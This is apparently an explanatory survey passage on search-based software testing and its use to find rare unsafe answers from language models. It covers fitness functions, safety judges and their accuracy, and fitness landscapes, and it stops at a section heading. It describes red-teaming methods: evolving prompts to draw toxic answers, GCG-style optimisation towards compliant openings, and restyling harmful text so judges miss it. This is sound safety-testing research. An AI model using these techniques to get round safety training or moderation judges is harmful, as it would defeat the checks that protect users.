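# Search-based software testing applied to rare unsafe behaviour in language models

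## What search-based testing is and how it applies to a language model

Search-based software testing is a family of methods for finding inputs that make a program fail. The tester writes a function that scores each input by how close it came to causing a failure, and an optimisation algorithm looks for inputs with better scores. These methods date from the 1970s and were developed on ordinary programs such as numerical routines, Java classes and the parking systems of cars. In the 2020s researchers began to apply them to large language models, where the input is a prompt and the failure is often an unsafe answer.

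The system under test is the program or model whose failures the tester is looking for, and a failure-inducing input is one that makes it fail. The usual baseline is random search, which draws inputs from the same space but ignores the scores. Random search works well on simple programs but rarely meets conditions that few inputs satisfy. *Search-based Software Test Data Generation* (McMinn, 2004), a survey of the field, gives the example of a program that classifies triangles by their side lengths. One branch runs only when all three sides are equal. If the sides are whole numbers from 1 to 100, a random draw has a 1 in 10,000 probability of reaching that branch, and that probability falls with the square of the range.

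### The search loop

*Search Based Software Engineering*, a tutorial by Harman, McMinn and colleagues, lists two things a tester needs to begin: a representation of the inputs that an algorithm can manipulate, and a fitness function, which is the graded score. The algorithm itself is usually ready-made. Many of the tools use an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps a population of inputs and improves it over successive generations.

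1. Draw a first population of inputs at random.
2. Run the system under test on each input and record the output.
3. Score each result with the fitness function.
4. Select parents, favouring the inputs with better scores. In tournament selection, for example, the algorithm picks two inputs at random and usually keeps the fitter one.
5. Produce new inputs from the parents by crossover, which combines parts of two inputs, and mutation, which makes a small change to one.
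6. Go back to step 2 with the new inputs, and stop when the budget of time or test runs ends.

McMinn gives a numerical example of crossover. Each input is three integers between 0 and 255, stored as 24 binary digits. Crossover cuts the parents (0, 255, 0) and (255, 0, 255) after the twelfth digit and swaps their tails, producing the offspring (0, 240, 255) and (255, 15, 0). Mutation then flips each digit with a low probability, usually below 0.01.

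If selection favours the best inputs too strongly, their descendants take over the population and the search settles early on one region, but if it favours them too weakly, the search makes little progress.

The representation matters because the possible mutations define which inputs are neighbours. In standard binary code, 7 is 0111 and 8 is 1000, so moving between these adjacent numbers takes four bit flips. A Gray code puts them one flip apart, and McMinn reports that Gray codes generally do better in practice.

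### Oracle and fitness function

The oracle is the procedure that decides whether an output is a failure. The fitness function ranks outputs, and the search uses that ranking to choose which inputs to vary next. Without a fitness function, nearly every early input would get the same "no" from the oracle, and the search would have no basis for choosing among them. The oracle is also necessary because a ranking doesn't establish which outputs count as failures.

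Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, define a test oracle as a function that returns true or false. They also allow a probabilistic oracle, which returns a number between 0 and 1. This number can stand for the probability that the behaviour is acceptable, whereas a fitness score measures the distance to a failure. They also point out that decades of progress in generating inputs did not solve the problem of checking outputs. Where no specification or automatic check exists, a person has to judge the output.

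In work on language models, a judge, which is a language model or classifier that scores another model's output, often both guides the search and decides whether an output counts as a failure. *ToxSearch* (2025), a tool that evolves prompts to draw toxic responses, uses the toxicity score from an external moderation service as its fitness and calls the same service its "moderation oracle". This is convenient, but a single error in the judge can then steer the search towards an output and cause that output to be wrongly counted as a failure.

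### The problem stated formally

The following definition comes from Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026), in *STELLAR*, who built a testing tool for language-model applications. A search-based testing problem is a tuple

P = (AUT, D, F, O)

- AUT is the application under test, that is, the system under test.
- D ⊆ ℝⁿ is the input domain. Each point x = (x₁, …, xₙ) encodes one test input.
- F: D → ℝᵐ is the fitness function. It returns m scores, one per criterion.
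- O: ℝᵐ → {0, 1} is the oracle. The input x is failure-inducing if O(F(x)) = 1.

One of their systems is an in-car assistant that recommends places to go. A driver might say, "Direct me to an Italian restaurant, rated minimum 4." The search works on a list of features rather than on the sentence itself. The features include venue type, cuisine, minimum rating, politeness and dropped words, and each value is coded as a number. For instance, if the possible ratings are 3.5, 4, 4.5 and 5, the rating 4 becomes 0.25. A separate language model turns the features into a request, and the assistant replies with a sentence and a structured record of the venue.

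One score rates the text of the reply on relevance, brevity and whether it offers a next step. The other measures how well the venue fits the request, so a Chinese restaurant or one rated 3.5 would lower it. The search tries to lower both scores, and the oracle counts a failure when either falls below 0.75. Crossover might swap the cuisines of an Italian restaurant rated 4 and a German bar rated 5. Mutation might turn the Italian restaurant into a French bakery.

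The definition simplifies the practice in two ways. It treats F as a function of the input alone, although the score depends on the answer, and the same input can produce different answers. It also bases the oracle's verdict only on the scores. In their safety tests, however, Sorokin and colleagues guide the search with a judge's score from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe), because they consider a binary verdict too coarse for this, and get a separate yes-or-no judgement after the search ends.

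### A short history

Search-based testing dates back to Miller and Spooner's *Automatic Generation of Floating-Point Test Data* (1976). The existing approach, symbolic execution, derived the algebraic conditions an input must satisfy to follow a given path through a program. Miller and Spooner instead computed a number from the path's conditions and searched for inputs that maximised it. They tried this on a matrix routine and a sorting method. In 1990 Bogdan Korel extended the idea to Pascal programs. His method ran the actual program and, when execution left the desired path, adjusted the input variables one at a time. It chose the adjustments using the branch distance, which measures how far a condition in the code is from being true.

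Harman and Jones (2001) named the wider field in *Search-based software engineering*, where they argued that classic problems across software engineering could be recast as search problems. Testing remained the largest part of the field. In *The Maturation of Search-Based Software Testing*, Cohen counts 927 testing papers among the 1,729 in the field's publication repository up to 2017.

Usable tools came later. *EvoSuite* (Fraser and Arcuri, 2011) evolves whole suites of tests for Java classes towards a coverage criterion, a rule that lists what the tests must exercise. It also proposes possible oracles for them. Facebook later used search-based testing in production on its mobile apps, which Cohen regards as the field's biggest step into industry. She still lists the oracle among the field's main open challenges because, unlike crashes, most failures are not easy to detect.

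The use of search-based testing on language models has grown quickly. *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to their first tool, keeps the formal definition above and reports more than one million tests on five systems.

### How a language model differs from ordinary code

Text has no obvious measure of nearness, unlike numbers, where 31 is next to 30. The in-car tool avoids this problem by searching over features, but its 13 features still allow 11,664,000 combinations, each of which a driver could phrase in many ways. *ToxSearch* works on free text and uses a second language model to rewrite one prompt or blend two. Because that model samples its output, the same prompts can produce different new prompts, so an input has no fixed set of neighbours.

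*Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (2025) points out that a response depends on the earlier dialogue, the state of the system and outside knowledge, as well as the prompt. A tester who keeps only the last message may therefore be unable to reproduce a failure.

A language model can also give different answers to the same input, because it typically samples from the probabilities it assigns to possible continuations. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that answers can differ even with sampling turned off, when the model always takes the most probable next token, because of details of implementation and hardware. A single safe answer is therefore weak evidence that an input is safe.

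Ordinary programs often lack a full specification, but a tester can frequently say what output a given input should produce. For applications built on language models, correctness is often "distributional rather than point-valued", in the words of *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026). Several different answers may be acceptable, and which ones are may depend on who is asking. A judge therefore decides whether an output is acceptable, often without a written standard. In *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, Mughal and Bilal (2026) reviewed studies in which a language model writes an oracle or acts as one, and found that just over half reach a verdict with no specification. Their review covers software testing in general, so the figure does not describe safety judges in particular, but safety testers face a similar difficulty because they have little basis for defending a verdict that someone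 disputes.

The last difference is where the fitness score comes from. Korel's method computed how far an input was from satisfying the conditions in a program's code. A language model's code, however, performs much the same arithmetic whether the model answers a request or refuses it. Whether it refuses depends on billions of learned numbers, and no readable line of code states the condition for refusing. The tester has to build a score from something else, usually the text of the answer.

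### Two senses of "rare"

An unsafe answer can be rare because few inputs provoke it, or because a given input provokes it in only a few samples. Write M(x) for the distribution of answers that the model gives to input x, and let O(o) = 1 when the oracle counts answer o as a failure (here the oracle takes the answer itself, not the scores). The failure rate of a single input is then

p(x) = P(O(o) = 1), with o drawn from M(x).

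Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this quantity the elicitation probability. A failure is rare within an input when p(x) is small but above zero. For rarity across inputs, let Q be the operational distribution, that is, the distribution of inputs the system receives in real use, and choose a threshold τ such as one half. A failure is rare across inputs when

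P(p(x) ≥ τ), with x drawn from Q,

is small.

Many inputs cause unsafe behaviour only rarely. Jones and colleagues found many queries with failure rates above zero but below 0.01, including some jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) that the model refused in most samples. Such inputs are easy to miss. If an input's failure rate is 0.001, ten samples will contain no failures 99% of the time, and a tester needs about 3,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing one.

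A guided search can outperform repeated sampling only if some inputs are more likely to cause failure than others. Suppose one model always fails on 1 input in 100,000 and never on the rest, while another fails with probability 1 in 100,000 on every input. Both have the same overall failure rate, and each has about a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100,000 independent queries. A good fitness function may lead a search to the first model's bad inputs. In the second model every input is equally likely to fail, so a guided search does no better than repeating the same query. Real models presumably lie somewhere between the two.

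### The argument for transfer

The case for using search-based testing on language models is an analogy with ordinary software, where guided search finds failures that random testing misses. Unsafe answers are also rare in a very large space of inputs, so guided search should find them too. The analogy rests on four premises, each of which can fail independently of the others. Guided search can beat random search only if the first two hold. The third matters for deciding when to stop searching, and the fourth for any claim about how the model behaves in use.

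1. A graded signal exists. Some harmless answers must be closer to a failure than others, and the score must reflect this. In ordinary code the program's own conditions can supply the signal, whereas for a language model it usually comes from a judge.
2. Neighbouring inputs have related scores. Otherwise a variation on a promising prompt is no better than a new prompt drawn at random.
3. Testers can measure the extent of testing. For ordinary code they can count the branches that their tests have run. Prompts come with no such list of parts to tick off.
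4. Failures found by search hold outside it. The input should fail again on new samples and in the view of a different judge, and it should say something about the prompts that real users send. A search keeps the most extreme of thousands of noisy scores, so some of its finds will owe their place to a lucky sample or a mistaken judge.

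## Fitness functions: measuring how close an input comes to failure

The first premise of the argument for transfer is that a graded signal exists. For ordinary code, testers compute this signal from the conditions in the program, but for language models they have tried several substitutes.

### Branch distance

Suppose a fault appears only when the condition x == 42 is true. If x is a 32-bit integer, a random draw has a probability of about 1 in 4 billion of satisfying it, as Arcuri and Galeotti (2021) point out in *Enhancing Search-Based Testing With Testability Transformations For Existing APIs*. The condition itself gives no help, because it is just as false for 50 as for 100,000. The branch distance separates the two:

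d(x) = |x − 42|

Here d(50) = 8 and d(100,000) = 99,958, and the search tries to reduce d to 0. From 50, a step to 49 lowers the distance to 7 and a step to 51 raises it to 9, so the search can find the right direction by comparing the two scores. *Causes and Effects of Fitness Landscapes in System Test Generation* (Sahin, Zhang and Arcuri, 2025) uses the same function as an example of an easy search. The function's graph is a V with a single lowest point, and every small step towards 42 lowers d.

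For the condition y == z, the distance is |y − z|. For x < 42, it is x − 42 + K when the condition is false and 0 when it is true. Testers add the constant K, often 1, because x − 42 alone would be 0 at x = 42, where the condition is still false.

### Approach level

A target often lies behind several conditions. Baars, Harman and colleagues (2011), in *Symbolic Search-Based Testing*, give this example in C:

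```
if (x == 0)
  if (y == z)
    if (x == z)
      // target
```

The approach level is the number of conditions on the way to the target that the input never reached. An input that fails at the first condition has an approach level of 2, because it never reached the other two. One that fails at the last has an approach level of 0. The usual fitness function adds the branch distance d at the condition where the input failed:

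fitness = approach level + d/(d + 1)

The following table applies this to four inputs, with K = 1.

| Input (x, y, z) | First false condition | Approach level | d | d/(d + 1) | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 3, 9) | x == 0 | 2 | 6 | 0.857 | 2.857 |
| (0, 3, 9) | y == z | 1 | 7 | 0.875 | 1.875 |
| (0, 9, 9) | x == z | 0 | 10 | 0.909 | 0.909 |
| (0, 0, 0) | none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Normalising the distance d as d/(d + 1) keeps it below 1, so an input that gets one condition further always scores better. Without this step, the first three inputs would score 8, 8 and 10, and the one that got furthest would score worst.

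The choice of normalising function matters too. Baars and colleagues mention 1 − 1.001^(−d) as an alternative. In double-precision arithmetic this rounds to exactly 1 once d passes about 37,000, so all inputs beyond that distance get the same value. Arcuri (2013) compared normalising functions in *It Really Does Matter How You Normalise the Branch Distance*, found several flaws in the one most researchers used, and proposed a simpler one.

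A well-normalised score can still mislead the search. At (0, 9, 9), lowering z to 8 brings it closer to x but makes y == z false, and the fitness worsens from 0.909 to 1.667. Every other change to a single variable also worsens it, so a search that changes one variable at a time is stuck. Baars and colleagues attribute this to the function treating each condition in isolation. They analysed the code to find the conditions still ahead and added up their distances. At (0, 3, 9), the standard function gives the same reward for raising y to 4 as for lowering z to 8. Their sum gives a larger reward for lowering z, because that also helps with x == z. On industrial and open-source programs, their method reduced fitness evaluations by 23% on average for a local search and by 8% for a genetic algorithm.

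### The flag problem

Programmers often store the result of a condition in a boolean variable, or flag:

```
boolean flag = (x == 42);
if (flag) { ... }
```

The program behaves as before, but the condition that guards the branch now contains only the flag. Its distance is 0 when the flag is true and 1 when it is false, so 43 and 100,000 both score 1. In this situation, called the flag problem, evolutionary testing "degenerates to random testing", according to *Evolutionary testing in the presence of loop-assigned flags* (2004).

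The same thing happens without a visible flag. *Advanced White-Box Heuristics for Search-Based Fuzzing of REST APIs* (2023) gives the example of `x.equals("Hello")`, a string comparison that returns only true or false. Arcuri and Galeotti also describe library functions that stop with an error when their input is invalid. A function that converts text into a date, for instance, rejects a date with one wrong character the same way it rejects a string of random letters.

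### Testability transformation

Mark Harman and colleagues proposed a general remedy in *Testability transformation* (2004). The tester rewrites the program to restore the search's guidance, runs the search on the rewritten version, and tests the original with the inputs found. In the example above, the tester would replace `if (flag)` with `if (x == 42)`, which restores the distance |x − 42|. Harman and colleagues defined an algorithm for removing flags and found that it improved the performance of the search and the adequacy of the resulting tests.

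The rewritten program doesn't have to behave like the original, as long as inputs that are adequate for one are adequate for the other. If the tester cares about a single branch, the transformation may delete unrelated code. Arcuri and Galeotti could not do this, because their tool tries to cover a whole web service, so every line is a target. Instead, they replaced library functions with versions that return the same results and also report a distance. With these replacements, their tool found seven new faults in an industrial web service.

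For strings, the distance can be the edit distance, which is the fewest single-character insertions, deletions and changes needed to turn one string into another. "Hallo" is 1 away from "Hello", and "banana" is 6 away. Programs in Scratch, a visual programming language, often check whether two objects on the screen are touching. *Automated Test Generation for Scratch Programs* (2022) similarly replaces this yes-or-no check with the distance between the objects.

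All these repairs work because the missing information is still in the program. The code contains the number 42 or the string "Hello", so a tester who can read the code can compute how far an input is from that value.

### Candidates for language models

The most common fitness function for a language model scores its answer. The tester sends a prompt x, receives an answer y, and uses a judge J to compute a numerical fitness, J(x, y). This requires only the text of the answer, so it works on any model the tester can query. Its first weakness is noise, because answers to the same prompt vary and the score may come from only one of them, as in *ToxSearch*. Averaging over many answers reduces the noise but multiplies the number of queries.

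Sometimes the tester can compute the score without a judge. In their follow-up paper, Sorokin and colleagues tested an assistant that controls car functions. Each test records the state the driver asked for, and part of the fitness is the distance between that state and the one the assistant produced. If the driver asks for 22 degrees, a final setting of 17 is a worse error than 20. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) score responses by the severity of a behaviour and steer their tests towards more severe cases. They applied this to resource consumption, which a program can also measure. However, nobody has a formula for scoring most unsafe content.

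Another candidate is the probability that the model gives to an unsafe answer. The tester chooses a text t, made up of the tokens t₁ to tₘ, and adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens after the prompt:

log P(t | x) = log P(t₁ | x) + log P(t₂ | x, t₁) + … + log P(tₘ | x, t₁, …, tₘ₋₁)

Scoring a prompt by the log-probability of a compliant opening requires access to the model's output probabilities for text the tester chooses. Anyone who runs the model on their own hardware has that access, but a service that returns only text does not provide it. The score is useful because it can differ between prompts even if the model refuses all of them. Suppose the model refuses two prompts in every sample, but a compliant opening has a probability of 1 in 10,000 after the first prompt and 1 in 10 million after the second. The log-probabilities are −9.2 and −16.1, so the search can prefer the first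 prompt.

The main drawback is that the chosen text is only one of many possible unsafe answers. The quantity of interest is the failure rate p(x), the total probability of all answers that the oracle counts as failures. If t is one of these answers, P(t | x) is at most p(x) and may be far smaller. An answer of 200 tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹, even if the model nearly always gives an unsafe answer in some other wording. Testers may therefore aim for a short opening instead. GCG, an attack method from 2023, changes the end of a prompt to make an affirmative response more likely, but a model can begin with "Sure" and then say nothing harmful.

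The last candidate is a signal from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes between the prompt and the answer. A tester could train a small classifier on them to estimate how close the model is to complying. This requires access to the model's internals and a set of labelled examples. The classifier might also have learned something that merely accompanies refusal in those examples, and its score could then be wrong on the unusual prompts a search produces.

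### Four difficult kinds of answer

Scores based on the answer work poorly when the model gives a **flat refusal**. Two prompts that both lead to "I can't help with that" get the same score, even if a small change to one of them would make the model comply. *ToxSearch* reports a related problem. Many of its new prompts got low toxicity scores because of the model's safety training, and they diluted the search so much that they were removed from the population. The probability of a compliant opening can still separate prompts that get the same refusal, and internal activations might too.

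With **partial compliance**, a judge's score should be at its most useful, because the answers themselves differ. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of safety judges, had people rate answers on a scale from 1 to 5:

1. The model explicitly refuses.
2. It seems to engage but avoids the request.
3. It gives some relevant information, with significant caveats or gaps.
4. It largely complies, but with doubts or disclaimers.
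5. It complies fully.

A search could in principle use this scale as its fitness function. However, the scale measures the model's willingness to comply rather than the danger of its answer, since the raters counted instructions as harmful even if they would not work. The probability of an affirmative opening is less useful here because the same opening can lead to an answer at level 3 or level 5.

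**Harmless text with alarming words**, such as a news report about a poisoning, tends to get too high a score. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites earlier work in which judges relied more on malicious-sounding language than on whether the text contained real harmful knowledge. In its own dataset, an automatic judge had flagged all 6,642 answers as harmful, but people rated 5,205 of them harmless. (The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless the other way round, but it also reports that the most common rating was 1.) Many of these answers came from attacks that generate many attempts, which gives a judge many chances to be wrong. A probability score doesn't react to alarming words as such, but if the tester scores only the opening, a harmless answer that starts in the right way counts as a success.

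**Harmful text in a calm tone** tends to get too low a score. *ToxSearch* uses a toxicity classifier and defines toxicity as "a rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment likely to make someone leave a discussion". A polite explanation of how to do something dangerous doesn't fit that definition. Judges built for safety do better, but tone affects some of them too. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested four of them. It took 100 answers, half of them harmful, and used a language model to rewrite each one in other styles while keeping its content. Human annotators gave the rewritten answers almost exactly the same labels as the originals. The table gives the share of harmful answers that each judge called safe.

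| Judge | Original | Formal news style | Story |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| WildGuard | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.12 |

Rewriting the answers as stories increased the number of harmful answers the HarmBench classifier missed from 6 to 18 out of 50. Llama Guard 3 missed no more harmful answers than before, but it classified more of the harmless ones as harmful. Mixing harmful and harmless text had a larger effect. When Eiras and colleagues put harmless answers before and after each original answer, WildGuard, the most accurate judge on the unaltered set, classified every harmful answer as safe.

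Advice in regulated fields such as finance is also calm in tone, and judges disagree about when it is unsafe. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) tested six judges on answers to 300 questions about advice or automated decisions and 56 about violence and similar topics. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most answers in the first group unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice. The other five judges marked far fewer of them unsafe.

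They also translated the answers into five languages and checked whether each judge kept to its verdict. On the advice questions, Command-A kept to its safety verdict 98.7% of the time, but it also gave nearly every answer the same verdict. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was only 0.09, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. GPT-4o-mini gave every answer the same safety verdict in every language, so a search guided by that verdict would have had no direction. The study has no correct answers to compare with, so it measures the judges' consistency, not their accuracy.

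### How accurate judges are

Sorokin and colleagues tested their judges before using them to guide a search. They took 1,000 question-answer pairs from BeaverTails, a dataset with safety labels, and asked seven models for a yes-or-no verdict and for a graded score. They report the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged answers that are really unsafe) and recall (the share of unsafe answers that the judge flags):

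F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Judge | F1, yes-or-no verdict | F1, graded score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-V2-16B | 0.64 | 0.66 |

DeepSeek-V3 was the best judge when it had to answer yes or no and by far the worst when it had to give a graded score. The paper doesn't explain the drop, and the follow-up paper leaves this model out of the table. For the other six models, the form of the question made little difference. Sorokin and colleagues chose GPT-4o-mini, partly because it was fast, which matters when each run of the search needs about 1,000 judgements.

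An F1 of 0.79 is only moderately good. If precision and recall were equal, 21 of every 100 flagged answers would be safe, and the judge would miss 21 of every 100 unsafe ones. If half of the pairs were unsafe, a judge that labelled every pair unsafe would still score 0.67.

F1 is also not quite the right measure for a fitness function. It applies to yes-or-no labels, so the graded scores have to be split at a threshold, and F1 depends only on whether each score falls on the correct side. A search needs the scores to rank answers correctly, including those on the same side. GPT-4o-mini's 0.79 therefore doesn't establish that it can tell a firm refusal from a hesitant one. DeepSeek-V3 may still have ranked the answers well but used the scale in a way that didn't suit the threshold.

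A more suitable measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. It needs no threshold, and 0.5 is chance level. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested JailJudge, a judge developed for jailbreaks, on answers from Llama 3.1 8B and reports AUROCs from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the attack that produced the answers. On the five-level scale, individual judges' scores had no consistent relationship with the human ratings, and averaging several judges did not produce a clear one.

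These figures overstate the problem for judges in general, because the people in this study rated only answers that another judge had already flagged. This left out most of the plain refusals, which are easy to recognise. But once a search gets past the refusals, it has to choose among doubtful answers like these, and the scores were of little use for that.

Judges do better when the task defines success. In the car-control tests, GPT-4o-mini reached an F1 of 0.96 when judging whether the assistant had responded properly, although on only 50 examples. The driver asks for something specific, so a judge can compare the reply with the request, which a safety judge usually cannot do. All the judges in these studies are small or older models. Current frontier models may well be more accurate, but using them for every step of a search would cost more.

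### Is a refusal like a boolean flag?

For a tester who sees only the answers, a refusal works much like a flag, because the sampled text is the same whether the model is close to complying or very far from it. The comparison is imperfect, since refusals vary in wording and an evasive answer may be a step towards compliance. But none of these studies has shown that prompts with evasive answers are easier to turn into failures than prompts with firm refusals.

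Output probabilities can restore some of the guidance that the search loses through sampling, much as testability transformation does for flags. Sampling reduces a distribution to one answer, just as a flag reduces the distance |x − 42| to true or false. In both cases the tester recovers a number that the system had already computed or could easily compute, without changing the system under test.

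After a testability transformation, a distance of 0 still means that the original condition is true, but a high probability for a chosen text isn't equivalent to failure. The model may open with agreement and then give a harmless answer, or it may give a harmful answer that the tester didn't think of, so the search optimises a substitute for the failure.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* provides some evidence that this matters in practice. It followed several attacks, including GCG, as they optimised their prompts, and found that human raters did not judge later flagged answers to be consistently more harmful than earlier ones. The total number of harmful answers could still have risen, since people rated only the flagged ones.

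The first premise therefore holds only in part for language models. Testers compute branch distance from the condition that the input must meet, so it measures how far the input is from meeting that condition even when the program has done nothing unusual yet. A judge scores only the model's output. Its scores can guide a search when answers range from hesitant to fully compliant, provided that it ranks them correctly. When a model refuses almost everything, the judge has no differences to rank, and a tester without access to output probabilities or activations is left with something close to random search until a first prompt gets past the refusals.

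## Fitness landscapes: when small changes to an input guide the search

A graded score cannot guide a search if small changes to a promising prompt leave the score unchanged or move it unpredictably, even if the judge is accurate. The second premise of the argument for transfer is therefore that neighbouring inputs have related scores. Researchers have tested this premise for ordinary software by measuring the fitness landscape, and they have recently begun to do the same for prompts.

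### Neutrality and ruggedness

A fitness landscape is a triple (X, N, f):

- X is the set of possible inputs.
- N is the neighbour relation. For each input, it gives the inputs that one mutation can produce.
- f: X → ℝ is the fitness function.

The idea of a fitness landscape comes from the geneticist Sewall Wright, who in 1932 pictured fitness as height on a terrain. Changing any of the three parts changes the landscape. For example, switching to another judge changes the fitness function f, and switching to another mutation operator changes the neighbourhood N.

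Neutrality is the degree to which neighbours have the same fitness. A search wanders across the plateaus of a neutral landscape because no step looks better than any other. Ruggedness is the degree to which fitness jumps between neighbours and forms many local peaks. Fitness differences guide a search on a rugged landscape, but they may lead it to a low peak where every small step reduces fitness. A landscape can be both neutral and rugged, like terrain with wide terraces at random heights.

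### Measuring a landscape with a random walk

Most landscapes are too large to map, so researchers sample them with a random walk. They start with a random input and mutate it k times in succession (often 1,000), keeping every mutation regardless of its effect on fitness. They then compute several measures from the resulting series of fitness scores, f₁, f₂, …, fₖ. The definitions below come from Sahin and colleagues.

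Autocorrelation compares each score with the score s steps later:

r(s) = Σ (fᵢ − m)(fᵢ₊ₛ − m) / Σ (fᵢ − m)²

Here m is the mean score. The upper sum runs from i = 1 to k − s and the lower from i = 1 to k. The result lies between −1 and 1. A value near 0 means that a score does not help predict the next one, which is the usual sign of ruggedness.

Neutrality distance is t/k, where t is the length of the longest stretch of equal scores. Neutrality volume is z/k, where z is the total number of stretches, counting a score that differs from both its neighbours as a stretch of one. A flat landscape has a high neutrality distance and a low neutrality volume.

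For example, the walk 0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.7, 0.7 has k = 6. Its longest stretch of equal scores contains two scores, so the neutrality distance is 2/6, or 0.33. It has three such stretches, so the neutrality volume is 3/6, or 0.5. The autocorrelation r(1) is 0.10/0.28, or 0.36.

Autocorrelation cannot tell a slope from a plateau. The next table compares three imaginary walks of 1,000 steps.

| Walk | Autocorrelation r(1) | Neutrality distance | Neutrality volume |
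|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness rises by the same amount at every step | 0.997 | 0.001 | 1 |
| Fitness stays at 0 for 500 steps, then at 1 for 500 | 0.997 | 0.5 | 0.002 |
| Every score is an independent random number | about 0 | 0.001 | 1 |

A search could follow the slope of the first walk all the way, but the second walk gives it no direction except at a single step. Both walks have the same autocorrelation because each score is nearly always close to the one before it.

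### Java classes and web services

Albunian, Fraser and Sudholt (2020), in *Causes and Effects of Fitness Landscapes in Unit Test Generation*, used the test generator EvoSuite to measure the landscapes of 331 Java classes. They recorded a separate series of scores for every branch in the code during a walk through the landscape. They also ran a guided search for one minute per class. They ran both the walk and the search 30 times. A branch's success rate is the share of guided searches that covered it.

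Most of the landscapes were flat. On average, a branch's fitness did not change during the first 20% of a walk's steps, and a typical walk had only about five stretches of equal scores. In this study, neutrality distance is the number of equal scores at the start of the walk, and neutrality volume is the number of stretches. Albunian and colleagues then sorted the branches by whether the guided search and the random walk covered them in more than half of their runs.

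| Group | Autocorrelation | Neutrality distance (steps) | Neutrality volume (stretches) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: both covered it | 0.65 | 114 | 9 |
| Search: only the guided search did | 0.83 | 129 | 5 |
| Hard: neither did | 0.90 | 516 | 2 |
| Walk: only the random walk did | 0.85 | 258 | 4 |

They found three main causes of the plateaus. Some branches are in private methods, which a test can reach only through other methods, and the fitness function did not guide the search towards calling them. Other methods stop with an exception unless they receive a carefully prepared object. This happened in 42% of calls to methods with hard branches and in 8% of calls to methods with easy ones. The third cause was boolean flags, which reduce a distance to true or false.

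Sahin and colleagues repeated the analysis on 23 web services using EvoMaster, a tool that tests a service by sending it requests. They ran 30 random walks and 30 guided searches on each service, with 1,000 tests in each run. The tests reached 9,037 branches, meaning they executed the condition in front of each branch. The researchers excluded the 2,008 branches that neither method covered and analysed the remaining 7,029. The excluded branches probably include many flat ones, in which case the results understate the flatness.

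The mean autocorrelation over the 23 services was 0.865 and the mean neutrality distance was 0.82, meaning that the longest plateau took up 82% of a walk on average. Weighting by branches instead of services raises these means to about 0.92 and 0.90, because one large and almost completely flat service, languagetool, supplied more than half of the branches.

| Group | Branches | Autocorrelation | Neutrality distance | Neutrality volume |
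|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1,429 | 0.763 | 0.651 | 0.004 |
| Search | 1,047 | 0.908 | 0.923 | 0.003 |
| Hard | 4,437 | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.001 |
| Walk | 116 | 0.787 | 0.639 | 0.002 |

For the 4,437 hard branches, a neutrality volume of 0.001 means about one stretch of unchanged fitness in 1,000 steps, so the fitness typically never changed. Part of the reason is that a test of a web service runs only the code behind the requests it sends, and EvoMaster gives all branches outside that code a score of 0. In one service, a single test affected between 12 and 90 of the 168 branches.

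Guidance still helped on these landscapes. The guided search covered 47% of the lines of code on average, and the random walk covered 31%. However, the random walk is a weaker baseline than random search, because each of its tests is a mutation of the last one rather than generated independently.

### Why the more rugged branches were easier

In both studies, branches with more rugged landscapes were easier to cover, although textbooks treat ruggedness as an obstacle. Partial information content is one of the measures behind this result. To compute it, the tester labels each step of the walk as up, down or level, deletes the level labels, then deletes any label that repeats the one before it, and divides the number of labels left by the original number. The example walk above has the labels level, down, level, up, level. Only "down, up" remains, so the value is 2/5. The table gives each measure's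 Spearman (rank) correlation with the success rate.

| Measure | Java classes | Web services |
|---|---|---|
| Autocorrelation | 0.04 | −0.58 |
| Neutrality distance | −0.34 | −0.58 |
| Neutrality volume | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| Partial information content | 0.48 | 0.59 |

On these landscapes, "more rugged" mostly means "less flat". The highest partial information content of any web service was 0.014, so the fitness changed direction at most about 14 times in 1,000 steps. When fitness is usually flat, almost any variation can guide the search. This also explains the negative correlation for autocorrelation in the web services. Its high values came from scores that stayed the same, as in the second imaginary walk, rather than from slopes that a search could climb.

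Albunian and colleagues offer a second explanation. Easy branches had few distinct fitness values, so their ruggedness probably came from simple conditions, such as whether an object exists, rather than from slopes. These conditions flip between true and false many times during a walk. Each flip raises or lowers the fitness, and every second flip covers the branch. The correlation is then partly circular, because a branch looks rugged when random mutations often cover it. Branches that only the guided search covered had many distinct values, as expected if the search was following a slope.

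The studies contradict each other on one measure, density-basin information, which is the entropy of repeated labels (two ups, two downs or two levels in a row). Its values were near 1 in the study of Java classes and near 0 in Sahin and colleagues' study of web services. Sahin and colleagues checked their code and asked for the original raw data, but the author who replied no longer had access to it. They think either study could contain an error. The formula supports their values, because if nearly every step is level, one pattern has a probability close to 1 and the entropy must be close to 0. Even without this measure, the others support the finding that the landscapes are flat.

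### Helping a stalled search

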